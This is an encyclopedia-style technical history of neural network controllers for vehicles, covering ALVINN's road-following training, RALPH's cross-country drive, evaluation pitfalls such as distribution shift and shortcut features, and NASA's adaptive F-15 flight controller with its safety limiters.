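# Neural network control of aircraft, from ALVINN and road following to collision avoidance and drone guidance

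## What changes when a neural network is the controller

A controller is the part of a vehicle that turns measurements into commands, such as a steering angle or a motor speed. Engineers usually write controllers by hand, as short formulas with a few adjustable numbers. In neural network control, a neural network does all or part of that work. The network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from data. In 1988 a network steered a van along a path through the Carnegie Mellon University campus. Since then researchers have used networks to correct the flight of an F-15 with faulty control surfaces, replace the tables in a collision avoidance system, guide drones by camera, and fly fighter jets. This history includes road vehicles because the main training methods and the first recorded failures come from them.

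### The feedback loop and three separate jobs

A quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, hovers over a fixed spot by repeatedly correcting its position. Its sensors measure its position and motion, and the controller compares these with the target and sets new motor speeds. The drone moves, a gust pushes it a little, and the sensors measure again. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) calls this loop of sensing, computation and actuation the central concept in control. Nobody needs to know the wind or the drone's exact weight in advance, because the next measurement will include their effect. But feedback can itself cause oscillation or even runaway behaviour. Åström and Murray also warn that the controller and vehicle have to be analysed together, because each influences the other. This matters for neural networks because the easiest way to test a network is on its own, without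 the vehicle.

A flying vehicle needs several such loops, each with a different job. The inner loop keeps the vehicle stable. PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, part of the documentation for a drone autopilot, describes a typical cascade in which the controller converts an error in position into a desired velocity, an error in velocity into a desired acceleration and from that a desired tilt, an error in tilt into a desired rate of rotation, and an error in that rate into a torque. The tilt and rotation stages are the inner loop, and a quadrotor without them tips over. The Wright brothers' first aircraft was also unstable, as Åström and Murray note, so the pilot had to do the inner loop's job by correcting the aircraft continuously.

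Guidance decides where the vehicle should go, such as along a road or between trees. A car needs little else from its steering because it stays upright without help from the controller. A steering network can therefore be wrong for a moment without the car tipping over.

Collision avoidance deals only with other aircraft. Regulators require one such system, TCAS, on all large commercial aircraft. *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on proving properties of neural networks, describes a successor that has a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists the inputs of ACAS Xu as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The output is one of five advisories, which *MUC-G4* (2025) gives as "clear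 of conflict", a weak turn to either side at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. The other control loops fly the turn. Saying that a neural network "flew" an aircraft can therefore mean very different things, depending on which job the network had.

### Gains and weights

The simplest hand-designed controller multiplies the error by a fixed number, the gain. The common PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) adds up three terms:

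command = K_P × error + K_I × accumulated error + K_D × rate of change of the error

For a quadrotor, the position and velocity stages in PX4 have eight named gains between them, and an engineer can explain what each one does. The PX4 documentation shows how this helps on a fixed-wing aircraft, where the torque from a given aileron deflection grows with the square of the airspeed. Gains that suit cruising speed therefore make the aircraft oscillate when it flies faster and follow commands poorly when it flies slower. The formula gives the correction, which is to multiply the PI part of the command by (V₀/V)², where V₀ is the airspeed at which the engineer tuned the gains and V is the current one. At twice the tuning speed, the ailerons move a quarter as far.

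A feedforward network passes numbers one way, from inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, through hidden units to outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, which lets the network represent relations that are not straight lines. The output units do the same with the hidden units' values, and their results give the command. During training, a program compares the network's output for each example with the correct output. The backpropagation algorithm then works backwards from the outputs to calculate how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

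Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a steering network with 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, connected by 4,950 weights. It is tiny by present standards. None of the weights is a gain in the sense above, because no single weight stands for airspeed or for how firmly the van should return to the middle of the road. A network this small is not completely opaque. Pomerleau could plot its weights and recognise detectors for the lines on a highway, but that is far from enough to show that the van will stay on the road.

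A neural network lets the designer use inputs, such as images, for which nobody knows how to write down a short formula. The main drawback is that the controller is harder to analyze. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* that designs in which one network was the entire controller sometimes coped well with large disturbances, but their stability often could not be proved mathematically. Designs that start from a model of the aircraft and add a network are easier to analyze, and their designers can often prove that the errors stay within bounds. However, these proofs rest on assumptions that many real vehicles do not meet, such as that sensors measure every relevant state of the system.

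### Four sources of a training signal

Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is. Much of a network's later success or failure depends on where that measure comes from.

The most common source of training examples is an expert. A person drives or flies while a computer records the sensor measurements and the person's actions, and training reduces the difference between the network's commands and the person's. This is called imitation learning, and the rule it produces for turning observations into actions is called a policy. The expert can also be a program, such as one that reads the exact position of every object from a simulator. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of driving networks, point out that such an expert may act on information that the network will not have on the road. Imitation also works poorly when the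 same image can require different actions. At a fork, the correct steering depends on where the driver wants to go, which the image does not show.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error rather than by copying correct answers, usually in simulation, where crashes do no damage. A formula gives it a numerical reward at each step, and training seeks to maximise the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below one so that later rewards count for less. The designer writes the reward formula, and a policy can earn a high reward in ways the designer did not intend. Guan and colleagues raise a version of this concern about driving, where training on a reward may fit the policy to the thresholds of a benchmark.

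With online adaptation, a neural network controller adjusts its weights during flight, using the gap between the aircraft's intended and actual motion. Emami and colleagues write the motion of an aircraft as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state (speeds, angles, rates of rotation), ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the command. The function f describes how the aircraft moves by itself, and g describes how strongly it responds to the command. Damage changes both functions, and the network can either estimate the new ones or produce the corrected command directly. The pilot needs help at once, but Emami and colleagues warn that high learning rates can push control surfaces to their limits and excite motions that the model leaves out. Adaptation also makes the system harder to approve, because the network may change during flight and no longer match the version that was tested.

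The last source of training data is an existing decision table. For ACAS Xu, engineers had computed a table of scores for every advisory in every situation, which takes more than 2 gigabytes of memory according to *Reluplex*. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) trained a network to approximate the table because it was too large for current avionics. The table supplies a target score for every entry, so the training data can cover the whole table without any flights, but the network inherits any flaws in the table.

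### Accurate on recordings, off the road

A system runs in closed loop when each command changes what the controller measures next, and in open loop when that connection is cut. For a driving network, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes open-loop evaluation as a test on part of the recorded dataset, without any driving. In closed-loop evaluation, the network drives a real or simulated car. A small calculation shows how much the two results can differ.

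Suppose a network steers a car 1.8 metres wide along a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side. The network is tested on recordings of a person who drove in the middle of the lane. On every image, its output is 0.1 degrees too far to the left. Its average error is 0.1 degrees after a minute of recording and still 0.1 degrees after an hour, because every image was taken from the car the person drove.

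The network now drives the car at 20 metres per second. The axles are 2.7 metres apart, so a wheel angle of 0.1 degrees puts the car on a circle with a radius of about 1,550 metres. After travelling s metres, the car has drifted sideways by roughly s²/3,100 metres, which is 13 centimetres after one second and 52 centimetres after two. It reaches the line after about 2.6 seconds.

A network that always steers 0.1 degrees too far left will keep drifting left if its answer stays the same as the car moves off centre. If it has also learned to steer back by one degree for every metre off centre, the correction cancels the bias at 10 centimetres, and the car can settle there safely, slightly left of the middle. The two networks get identical scores on the recordings because no image shows the car off centre. Pomerleau recognised early that a person who drives down the middle of the road never shows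 the network how to recover.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a network is used and those in its training data. Weather or a new city can cause it. In closed-loop control, the network's own steering can also cause it, because small mistakes carry the vehicle into unfamiliar situations where the network makes larger ones (compounding error).

Real driving networks show the same disagreement. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven of them. The network that predicted paths closest to the recorded human paths, with an error of 0.73, had the second-lowest score when it drove in a simulator (37.7). The best driver scored 65.9 with a larger error, 0.92. Seven networks are too few to rule out some relation between the two measures, but these results show no sign of a useful one.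 Recordings were more useful when the open-loop score checked the predicted path for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for progress. That score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving in the simulator across eight networks, though this sample is also small and the two rankings still differed in places.

A network can also score well by relying on a shortcut feature, an input that correlates with the right answer in training but does not determine it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple network received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, and matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset. Because a car's motion over the next few seconds mostly continues its current motion, a network with only these inputs can predict a recorded drive well, but it cannot detect a pedestrian.

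Testing in a simulator avoids relying on a fixed recording but introduces the simulation gap, the difference between simulator and real vehicle that makes a policy perform worse in reality. Pomerleau reports that this gap affected the first steering network, which became confused at a sharp bend after training on artificial roads that curved less than the test road.

### The systems in order

Neural road following developed through three systems. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first system initially on artificial images and later from a human driver. The second, DAVE, applied the approach to a small off-road vehicle. *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017) dates DAVE to 2005. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) recounts that NVIDIA built on it for a full-size car. The aircraft systems draw on all four training signals.

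| Year | Vehicle | Input | Output | Source of training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Navlab van (ALVINN) | Camera and laser range images | One of 45 turn curvatures | Correct steering for artificial road images |
| 1991 | Navlab van (ALVINN) | Camera image | Steering direction | Human driver |
| 1999–2009 | NASA's F-15B | Flight measurements | Estimates of the aircraft's response; later, corrections to commands | Training before flight; later, the controller's own error in flight |
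| 2005 | Small off-road car (DAVE) | Camera images | Steering | Human driver |
| Since 2013 | Small drones | Camera images | Steering commands | Mainly human demonstrations |
| 2016 | Road car (NVIDIA) | Camera image | Steering | Human driver |
| Since 2016 | Unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu networks) | Relative position, headings, speeds, time to loss of vertical separation, previous advisory | Scores for five advisories | Existing decision table |
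| From the late 2010s | Quadrotors | Measured motion | Motor or rotation commands | Reward in simulation |
| Since 2020 | Fighter jets, first simulated, then real | State of the aircraft and its opponent | Flight commands | Mainly reward in simulation |
| Since 2023 | Cars on public roads | Mainly camera images | Planned path or driving commands | Mainly human driving |

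## ALVINN: learning to steer from a human driver, 1988–1995

Dean Pomerleau developed ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) to steer the Navlab, a modified Chevy van with computers on board.

The 1988 network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, an 8 by 32 image from a laser range finder, and one number that recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. Besides these 1,217 inputs, it had 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, one of which estimated the road's relative brightness for use with the next image. Because relative brightness rarely changes between two images, the network could get this output right by copying the input. To prevent this, Pomerleau fed random values into that input early in training and supplied the true value only once the network had learned to estimate brightness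 from the image.

Pomerleau made the network smaller because of what he learned on the road. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that the camera image alone, without the brightness number, was enough to follow a single-lane road, and that a network with 5 hidden units could drive accurately. Another reason for the smaller network was that three ordinary workstations had replaced the van's Warp supercomputer. A later version, described in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, had only 4 hidden units.

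The 1988 network had 1,217 × 29 + 29 × 46 = 36,627 weights. The network with 5 hidden units had 4,950, and the one with 4 had 3,960. These counts exclude the constant that each unit adds to its sum.

### Thirty outputs, one steering command

The smaller networks had a row of 30 output units, each standing for one turn. The outermost units stood for left and right turns with a radius of 20 metres. From one unit to the next, the curvature (one divided by the radius) changed in equal steps of about 0.0034 per metre. On a straight road, a command one unit off therefore puts the van on a circle with a radius of about 290 metres.

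The obvious way to train such outputs is to set a target of 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the other 29. But then two almost identical images can need very different outputs. Suppose the road shifts slightly in the picture, and the correct direction moves from 15.4 to 15.6 along the row. The target for unit 15 drops from 1 to 0, and the target for unit 16 jumps from 0 to 1. Pomerleau used a target shaped like a hill instead:

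x_i = exp(−d_i²/10)

Here d_i is the distance, counted in units, between unit i and the correct direction. The 10, which he found by experiment, sets the width of the hill. If the correct direction lies halfway between two adjacent units, both have d = 0.5 and a target of 0.98. The targets for units further out on each side fall to 0.80, 0.54, 0.29, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.01. When the correct direction moves from 15.4 to 15.6, the target for unit 15 now falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, and no target changes by more than about 0.05.

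To steer, a program found the unit with the highest output and took the average position of the units in the hill around it, weighted by their outputs. This average could fall between two units, so the steering was finer than 30 fixed turns would allow. The 1988 version used only the highest output. At a fork, that network could produce high outputs for both roads at once, and its command often swung back and forth between them.

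### From artificial roads to a live driver

Pomerleau first trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road images, because collecting enough real ones under different conditions looked impractical. A program drew roads at various positions and angles, with different lighting and realistic noise. For each image it calculated the curvature that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres ahead. After 40 passes through the set, the network came within two units of the right answer on about 90% of new artificial images. It then drove the Navlab along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. A hand-programmed CMU system had recently driven the same course at one metre per second, but it ran on the faster Warp computer. ALVINN later reached 1.8 metres per second on the same path, and coped with rain and snow.

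Drawing the artificial images took about six hours of computing, and training took another 45 minutes on the Warp. A bigger problem was that the network could learn only about roads that the program drew. This caused its confusion at sharp curves, and multi-lane roads would have needed a far more complicated drawing program.

Pomerleau's solution was imitation learning from a human driver, with the network trained during the drive. He called this training "on-the-fly". Nobody had to draw training images, but a careful driver provided no examples of recovering from mistakes. Live images are also repetitive. After a long straight stretch, all the recent examples show the same steering direction, so the network forgets what it had learned about curves and steers straight ahead.

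Pomerleau considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose. Someone would then have had to turn learning off while the van left the middle of the road and back on while it returned, or the network would also have learned to swerve off the road. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different circumstances, including in traffic.

### Images of mistakes the driver never made

Pomerleau produced the swerves in software instead. From each camera image, a program made 14 more that showed the road as it would look if the van were up to 0.6 metres to either side and pointed up to 6 degrees away from its true heading. For each pixel in a new image, the program worked out which point on the ground the pixel showed and copied the matching pixel from the original. This assumed flat ground, which Pomerleau considered accurate enough even with hills and dips. The assumption also made the method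 fast, because a given shift always copied the same pixels and the computers could work out the pattern in advance.

Each new image needed its own correct answer, since a van that has drifted right should steer left. Pomerleau calculated it with a model called pure pursuit, in which the driver aims for a point a fixed distance ahead. The program followed the driver's actual steering arc for a distance l and assumed that the point it reached, T, was in the middle of the road. The shifted van should steer towards the same point, on an arc with radius

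r = (l² + d²) / 2d

where d is how far to the side of T the shifted van would end up if it drove straight ahead for the distance l. This depends on the sideways shift s, the rotation θ, and d_p, which is how far to the side of T the real van would have ended up if it had driven straight ahead:

d = cos θ × (d_p + s + l tan θ)

d_p = r_p − √(r_p² − l²)

The last formula uses r_p, the radius of the arc the driver was steering. Pomerleau found that the steering was accurate and stable from 5 to 55 mph when l was the distance the van covered in two to three seconds.

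Suppose the driver is going straight at 10 metres per second, so d_p is zero and l is 25 metres. If the program shifts the van by half a metre, d is 0.5 metres and r is about 625 metres, a very gentle turn back. If it also points the van 2 degrees further away from the middle, d rises to 1.37 metres and r falls to about 230 metres, a tighter turn.

Pomerleau checked the model against measurements of human drivers by Reid, Solowka and Billing. At 50 km/h, people had corrected a displacement of one metre with a turn radius between 511 and 1,194 metres. He reports a radius of 594 metres for the model, with a look-ahead of 2.3 seconds. The printed formula gives about 511 metres, which matches the sharpest turn in the human range, so the model may steer back somewhat more sharply than most people do.

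The shifted images added variety, but all 15 still came from the same moment, so Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 examples, replaced some of them with the 15 new ones in each cycle, and trained on the whole buffer. It mattered which examples he replaced. If he replaced the oldest first, a long right turn would fill the buffer with right turns. Random replacement helps somewhat, but the buffer still becomes biased on monotonous roads. Replacing the examples that the network handles best keeps the difficult ones, but some are difficult only because the driver's attention lapsed and he steered the wrong way. Such an example would stay in the buffer until the network learned to copy the mistake.

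In the 1991 version, he replaced the ten easiest examples and five random ones. He later settled on a simpler rule of dropping the example whose removal would bring the buffer's average steering direction closest to straight ahead, because he reasoned that left and right turns occur equally often in the long run.

Each training cycle took about 2.5 seconds and used one camera image. ALVINN learned to follow a road in roughly 100 cycles, or about four minutes of driving, so it needed only about 100 real images.

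### Three networks on a bicycle path

Pomerleau trained three networks on 150 metres of paved bicycle path to measure how much the shifted images and the buffer helped. Each then drove the van at 4 mph along a different 100-metre stretch with a straight part and bends in both directions. The training stretch ended in a long right turn, so a network that overlearned its most recent images would be easy to spot. He measured the van's distance from the middle of the path by hand.

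| Training scheme | Average position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Drove off the right side | – |
| Shifted and rotated images | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| Shifted and rotated images plus buffer | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

All three networks trained on the same number of images, so the differences came from which images they received. The network that left the path had seen the most real images. The test was in closed loop, but it covered only one short stretch of one path. Pomerleau did not try the buffer without the shifted images, so these results cannot show what the buffer would have achieved by itself.

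Pomerleau later compared a network trained with the full scheme against a human driver on the same stretch, when there were fewer leaves on it. Over three runs at 5 mph, the network averaged 1.6 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 7.2 cm. The person averaged 4.0 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 5.5 cm. The person was steadier but apparently misjudged where the middle of the van was. Pomerleau attributes the drop in the network's standard deviation, from 14.8 cm to 7.2 cm, to the reduced leaf cover.

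### A smear and a ditch

When the program shifts an image to simulate the van being a metre further to the right, the new view includes a strip of ground that the camera never saw. Pomerleau's first program filled each missing pixel with the nearest ground that the camera had seen, which smeared the white line on the right of the road sideways towards the edge of the picture. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to steer by it. The network then drove poorly on real roads because the camera's images of them had no smears.

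The corrected program filled each missing pixel from the nearest visible ground along a line parallel to the van's heading. Lane markings and road edges mostly run parallel to the road, so the white line now continued into the missing strip. Pomerleau trained one network with each method and compared their steering with a person's on 100 new images of a real two-lane road. The average error fell from 3.5 units to 2.2 with the corrected method. If the outermost units stood for the usual 20-metre turns, a constant error of 3.5 units on a straight road would carry the van about 60 cm sideways over 10 metres, compared with about 38 cm for 2.2 units.

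This was an open-loop test, and it exposed the shortcut because the recorded images contained no smears. If Pomerleau had tested the flawed network on shifted images from the same program, those images would also have contained smears, and the network would probably have scored well.

Pomerleau trained a network on a dirt road that looked much like the ground beside it but had a distinct ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction of training. In the other direction, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found that they detected the road itself only weakly and relied heavily on the position of the ditch. The weak road detectors were enough to keep the van on the road, but not to keep it steady.

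Shifting the images could not have prevented this, because the ditch is still on the right in every shifted image. More testing in the original direction would not have revealed the problem. Pomerleau recommends training on a wide enough variety of situations to reduce the effect of such features. For this road, driving it in both directions might have been enough, but it is hard to know in advance which kind of variety will matter.

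He also found it more efficient to train separate networks for different kinds of road than to train one for everything. A simple rule was enough to combine a road-following network with an obstacle-avoidance network. The road follower steered unless the obstacle network's output was a sharp turn. Choosing between a network for one-lane roads and another for two-lane roads is harder, because the system has to determine which network's output is reliable.

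### Estimating reliability by redrawing the image

In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1992), Pomerleau proposed a way to estimate the network's reliability from the network itself. He added another 960 outputs, one for each pixel, and trained the network to reproduce its input image while it learned to steer. The image passes through a handful of hidden units, which cannot hold all its details, so they learn to represent features that are common in the training images, such as road edges in their usual places. When the van reaches an unfamiliar kind of road, the network reproduces the image poorly.

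The measure of similarity is the correlation between the actual image I and the reconstruction R:

ρ(I, R) = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R)

The first term is the average of the pixel-by-pixel product of the two images, and σ_I and σ_R are the standard deviations of their pixel values. For example, if a four-pixel image is (0, 0, 1, 1) and its reconstruction is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6), every pixel is wrong but ρ = 1, because the two differ only in overall brightness and contrast. If the reconstruction is (0.6, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2), then ρ = 0. Pomerleau chose correlation because it is unaffected by overall brightness and contrast, which can vary even on a familiar road.

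He tested the method on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a one-lane path and became a two-lane street, using a network trained for one lane. The reconstruction error, 1 − ρ, had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error, measured as the difference in curvature between the network's steering and a person's. That is impressive, but it comes from one short stretch where the road type changed partway. Much of the correlation may reflect that change, in which case the method would be worse at predicting smaller errors on a familiar road.

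The system used the estimate to set the van's speed, driving faster when the reconstruction was good. A sharp rise in reconstruction error near an intersection on the map also helped the system work out where it was. The Navlab drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph by running several networks at once and using the one with the best reconstruction. Because each network was scored independently, the system could also recognise when none of them suited the road, which a method that only ranks the networks cannot do.

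Pomerleau attributes the method's success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training situations. A network that could redraw any image would give no warning when it saw an unfamiliar one. He worried that redrawing the whole image would make the hidden units represent features that are useless for steering, but his tests showed no loss of performance. He had not tried the method outside driving. A more basic limit is that the method measures only how familiar an image is, and a network can steer badly on a familiar image if the driver's examples were wrong. Engineers later built other kinds of monitors for neural networks in aircraft.

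### Longer drives and the limits of retraining

The Navlab's hydraulic drive could not exceed 20 mph, and in early tests ALVINN covered at most half a mile before reaching a dead end or a difficult intersection. On a faster vehicle it drove at up to 55 mph, and Pomerleau reports drives of up to 22 miles without intervention. The catalogue description of his *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1993) gives the record as 21.2 miles along a highway in traffic, presumably the same drive. ALVINN processed 15 images per second, so at top speed it travelled about 1.6 metres between images. A hand-programmed system by Dickmanns had already driven faster, reaching 60 mph on the German autobahn by tracking features such as lane markings, but ALVINN could also learn to drive on dirt roads, bicycle paths and suburban streets. Calculating how often ALVINN failed would require the total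 distance driven and the number of times a person had to take over, not just the longest drive.

By 1995, CMU was also considering ALVINN as a warning system for drowsy or distracted drivers. A US government report on CMU-led research, NHTSA's *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Countermeasures Using IVHS Countermeasures* (1995), describes tests in simulated fog. The team trained ALVINN on clear images from three kinds of road, then tested it on other images from the same roads after reducing the visibility with software. Accuracy stayed reasonably good down to a visibility of about 300 metres and fell quickly below that.

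Retraining was a more serious obstacle. When the road changed, for example in how its lanes were marked, ALVINN needed about two minutes of new examples and could not give warnings during that time. It also needed the driver to steer correctly while it learned, which a driver who is falling asleep may not do. A library of networks trained in advance only partly solved the problem.

### RALPH and the drive across America

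The same team also tested RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler), which splits steering into three steps: sampling the image, finding the curvature of the road, and finding the vehicle's position in the lane (Pomerleau 1995, *RALPH*). According to NHTSA, RALPH takes a section of the camera image that typically covers the road from 20 to 70 metres ahead and converts it to a view in which the lane markings run parallel. For each of several possible curvatures, it then shifts the rows of the image sideways to undo the supposed bend and adds up the brightness in every column. If the guess is right, a lane marking falls into the same few columns, and the sums change abruptly at its edges. A wrong guess spreads the marking over many columns and makes the changes gradual, so RALPH chooses the curvature with the sharpest changes.

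RALPH also uses the column sums to find the vehicle's position in the lane. It compares them with a template of 32 numbers that records how the road looks when the vehicle is centered in its lane. It slides the current sums left and right to find the best match, and the size of that shift gives the vehicle's offset from the center.

RALPH takes only the template from the road. People programmed the rest of this procedure, including the search for the curvature and the rule for comparing columns. RALPH can record a new template in under a tenth of a second when the driver centres the car and presses a button, choose one from a library, or gradually blend the current view into its template. It also keeps building a template from the road 70 to 100 metres ahead, and switches to it if the road's appearance changes when the car gets there. This takes about two seconds and needs no human help.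 RALPH adapts without hidden units or trained weights, and it does not imitate a driver's steering.

RALPH, not ALVINN, steered on CMU's best-known drive. According to Crowe's *Back to the Future* (2015), Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, a doctoral student, set out across the United States in a minivan on July 23, 1995. NHTSA gives the route as Washington, DC to San Diego, while Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* (2025) gives Pittsburgh as the starting point. RALPH handled only the steering, and the researchers worked the throttle and brake.

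*Where autonomous vehicles will go next*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, states that the vehicle steered itself for more than 98% of the 2,850 miles. NHTSA's figure of 98.2% measures something slightly different: the share of the trip for which RALPH's suggested steering agreed with the driver's. The two counted as agreeing if the difference would cause less than 0.04 g of sideways acceleration. This threshold is fairly generous, because a difference just below it would move the car about 20 cm sideways in one second and nearly 80 cm in two if nobody corrected it.

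RALPH could follow some roads without visible lane markings. On California freeways it followed the line of oil spots down the middle of the lane, and in rain it used the tracks the car in front left on the wet pavement. It lost the road for about 54 miles in all. Much of that was on a 10-mile stretch of new, unpainted highway in Kansas, where the edge of the pavement was invisible at night. It had the most difficulty in city traffic, where the markings were often missing or hidden behind other cars.

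## Networks that learn in flight: NASA's F-15 programme, 1999–2009

ALVINN needed about two minutes of correct steering from a person to learn a new kind of road. An aircraft that has just lost part of its tail leaves far less time to adapt, and its pilot has never flown it in that condition. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the example of a B-1A bomber that crashed in 1984 after its wing sweep changed without a matching transfer of fuel. The aircraft's stability changed by more than its control system could handle. Pilots have landed other badly damaged aircraft safely, but Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, attribute those landings to great skill and great luck. They hoped online adaptation would reduce the need for both.

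Engineers had worked on adaptive autopilots since the early 1950s. In 1967 an X-15 rocket plane crashed while using a control system that adapted in flight but had no neural network. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues blame this crash for a decline in research on adaptive control.

NASA and Boeing tried again with the Intelligent Flight Control System, which ran from 1999 to 2009. They used a heavily modified F-15B with canards, an extra pair of small surfaces in front of the wings. No mechanical link connected the pilot's stick to the control surfaces, so software could change how the aircraft responded to the stick. The software could also simulate damage by freezing a surface or moving it the wrong way.

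### The first generation: corrections that the controller never received

NASA began with indirect adaptive control, in which a program estimates how the aircraft now behaves and the controller calculates its commands from those estimates. The alternative is direct adaptive control, in which the network changes the commands in response to errors without first working out what is wrong with the aircraft.

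The controller calculated its gains from numbers called aerodynamic derivatives. One of them describes how the force that pitches the nose up or down changes with the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. A network trained before flight supplied these numbers for the current speed, angles and control surface positions. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the network needed much less memory than the usual tables.

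However, the team had trained the first network on data for square engine nozzles, and the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed until after the 1999 flights, in which the wrong derivatives made the aircraft handle poorly in pitch. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team deliberately left the mistake in place to see whether a second network, learning in flight, could correct it.

In the 2003 test, a computer moved the control surfaces at different frequencies for 15 seconds so that an estimation program could separate their effects. Two such manoeuvres gave corrections of 0.0025 and 0.0024 for the effect of angle of attack on pitching, a change of more than half the original value. The corrections for its effect on vertical force were less consistent, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. The second network learned from the estimates that passed a set of confidence tests. The team had also cut the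 number of derivatives to estimate from 26 to 13, because a pilot's inputs move several surfaces together and the program could not separate their effects.

The aircraft recorded the learned corrections and sent them to the ground, but the controller kept using the uncorrected values. When the team added the corrections to a simulator, the predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, the best level. Because the learning was in open loop, the test could not show how flying with the corrections would affect the next estimates.

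### The second generation: a network that adds a correction

The second generation used direct adaptive control and flew with its network in the control loop from 2006. It built on a design by Calise and others, who had worked on a tailless fighter.

The controller first passes the pilot's stick movement through a reference model, a formula for how an aircraft with good handling would respond. For roll, the desired rate rises smoothly towards a value proportional to the stick movement. The model gives a desired rate x_ref and a desired acceleration ẋ_ref.

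Dynamic inversion then works out which control surface movements would produce that acceleration. It starts from a simplified description of the aircraft, ẋ = Ax + Bu, where A describes how the aircraft moves by itself and B how it responds to the surface commands u. Solving for u gives

u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax)

where ẋ_c is the acceleration that the controller asks for. If A and B were exactly right, the aircraft would follow the reference model. They are never exactly right, so a PID controller calculates a correction, U_dd, from the tracking error, which is the difference between the desired and measured rates. The network supplies another correction, U_ad:

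ẋ_c = ẋ_ref + U_dd − U_ad

The network is much simpler than ALVINN. It has no hidden units and only multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) lists 7 weights for pitch, 6 for roll and 10 for yaw. The pitch inputs include the pitch command, the tracking error, the angle of attack, and the commands for roll and yaw. Each weight works like an extra gain, so its meaning is clear.

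Suppose the pilot asks for a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared, but one half of the tail is stuck and the aircraft delivers only 5. If the weight on the pitch command is −1, the controller subtracts −10 from the command, which doubles it to 20 and restores the full 10. The aircraft's software limited this weight to −0.5, which on its own would bring the acceleration up to only 7.5.

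During flight, each weight w changes according to

ẇ = −G(Z·b + L·|Z|·w)

Here b is the input that the weight multiplies, G is the learning rate, and Z is the learning signal, a mixture of the tracking error, its accumulated value and its rate of change. The first term changes the weight whenever error and input occur together. The second term, the damping, pulls the weight towards zero and stops it from growing without limit. With a steady positive error and b = 1, the two terms cancel at w = −1/L. If L is 2, the weight stops at −0.5, and G affects only how quickly it gets there.

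The computer updated the weights 80 times a second, but only when the error was larger than a threshold. The range of errors below the threshold is called a dead zone. The team set the threshold 20% above the errors that a healthy aircraft produced in simulated manoeuvres, so that the network would not keep adapting when nothing was wrong with the aircraft.

A mathematical proof guaranteed that the tracking error and the weights of this type of controller would stay within bounds. This did not rule out steady oscillation, because an aircraft can oscillate steadily while its error stays within bounds.

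### Limiting a runaway network

The network ran on a single computer with no duplicate to check it. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues were most concerned that a fault would send a large, sustained command to the control surfaces.

The first safeguard was a set of limits on quantities such as angle of attack, rotation rates and acceleration. If the aircraft exceeded one, the conventional controller took over. In simulation, a runaway pitch command triggered this switch at 6 g, which was too late because the aircraft was already rotating so fast that it reached about 10.5 g.

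The team added a "floating limiter", a window that slowly follows the network's command. The command can change at any speed inside the window. It can also move a long way gradually, as it must when the aircraft needs a new balance after damage. If the command reaches the edge of the window, the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If it stays at the edge for a fraction of a second, the conventional controller takes over. In the same simulation, the limiter reduced the peak to about 2.3 g.

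To test the limiter, the team inserted a runaway command at every half second of a simulated manoeuvre and calculated the loads on the airframe. They flew only manoeuvres in which the predicted loads stayed within 80% of the design limit. The limiter caused no false alarms during normal flying, but aggressive flying disengaged the network a few times.

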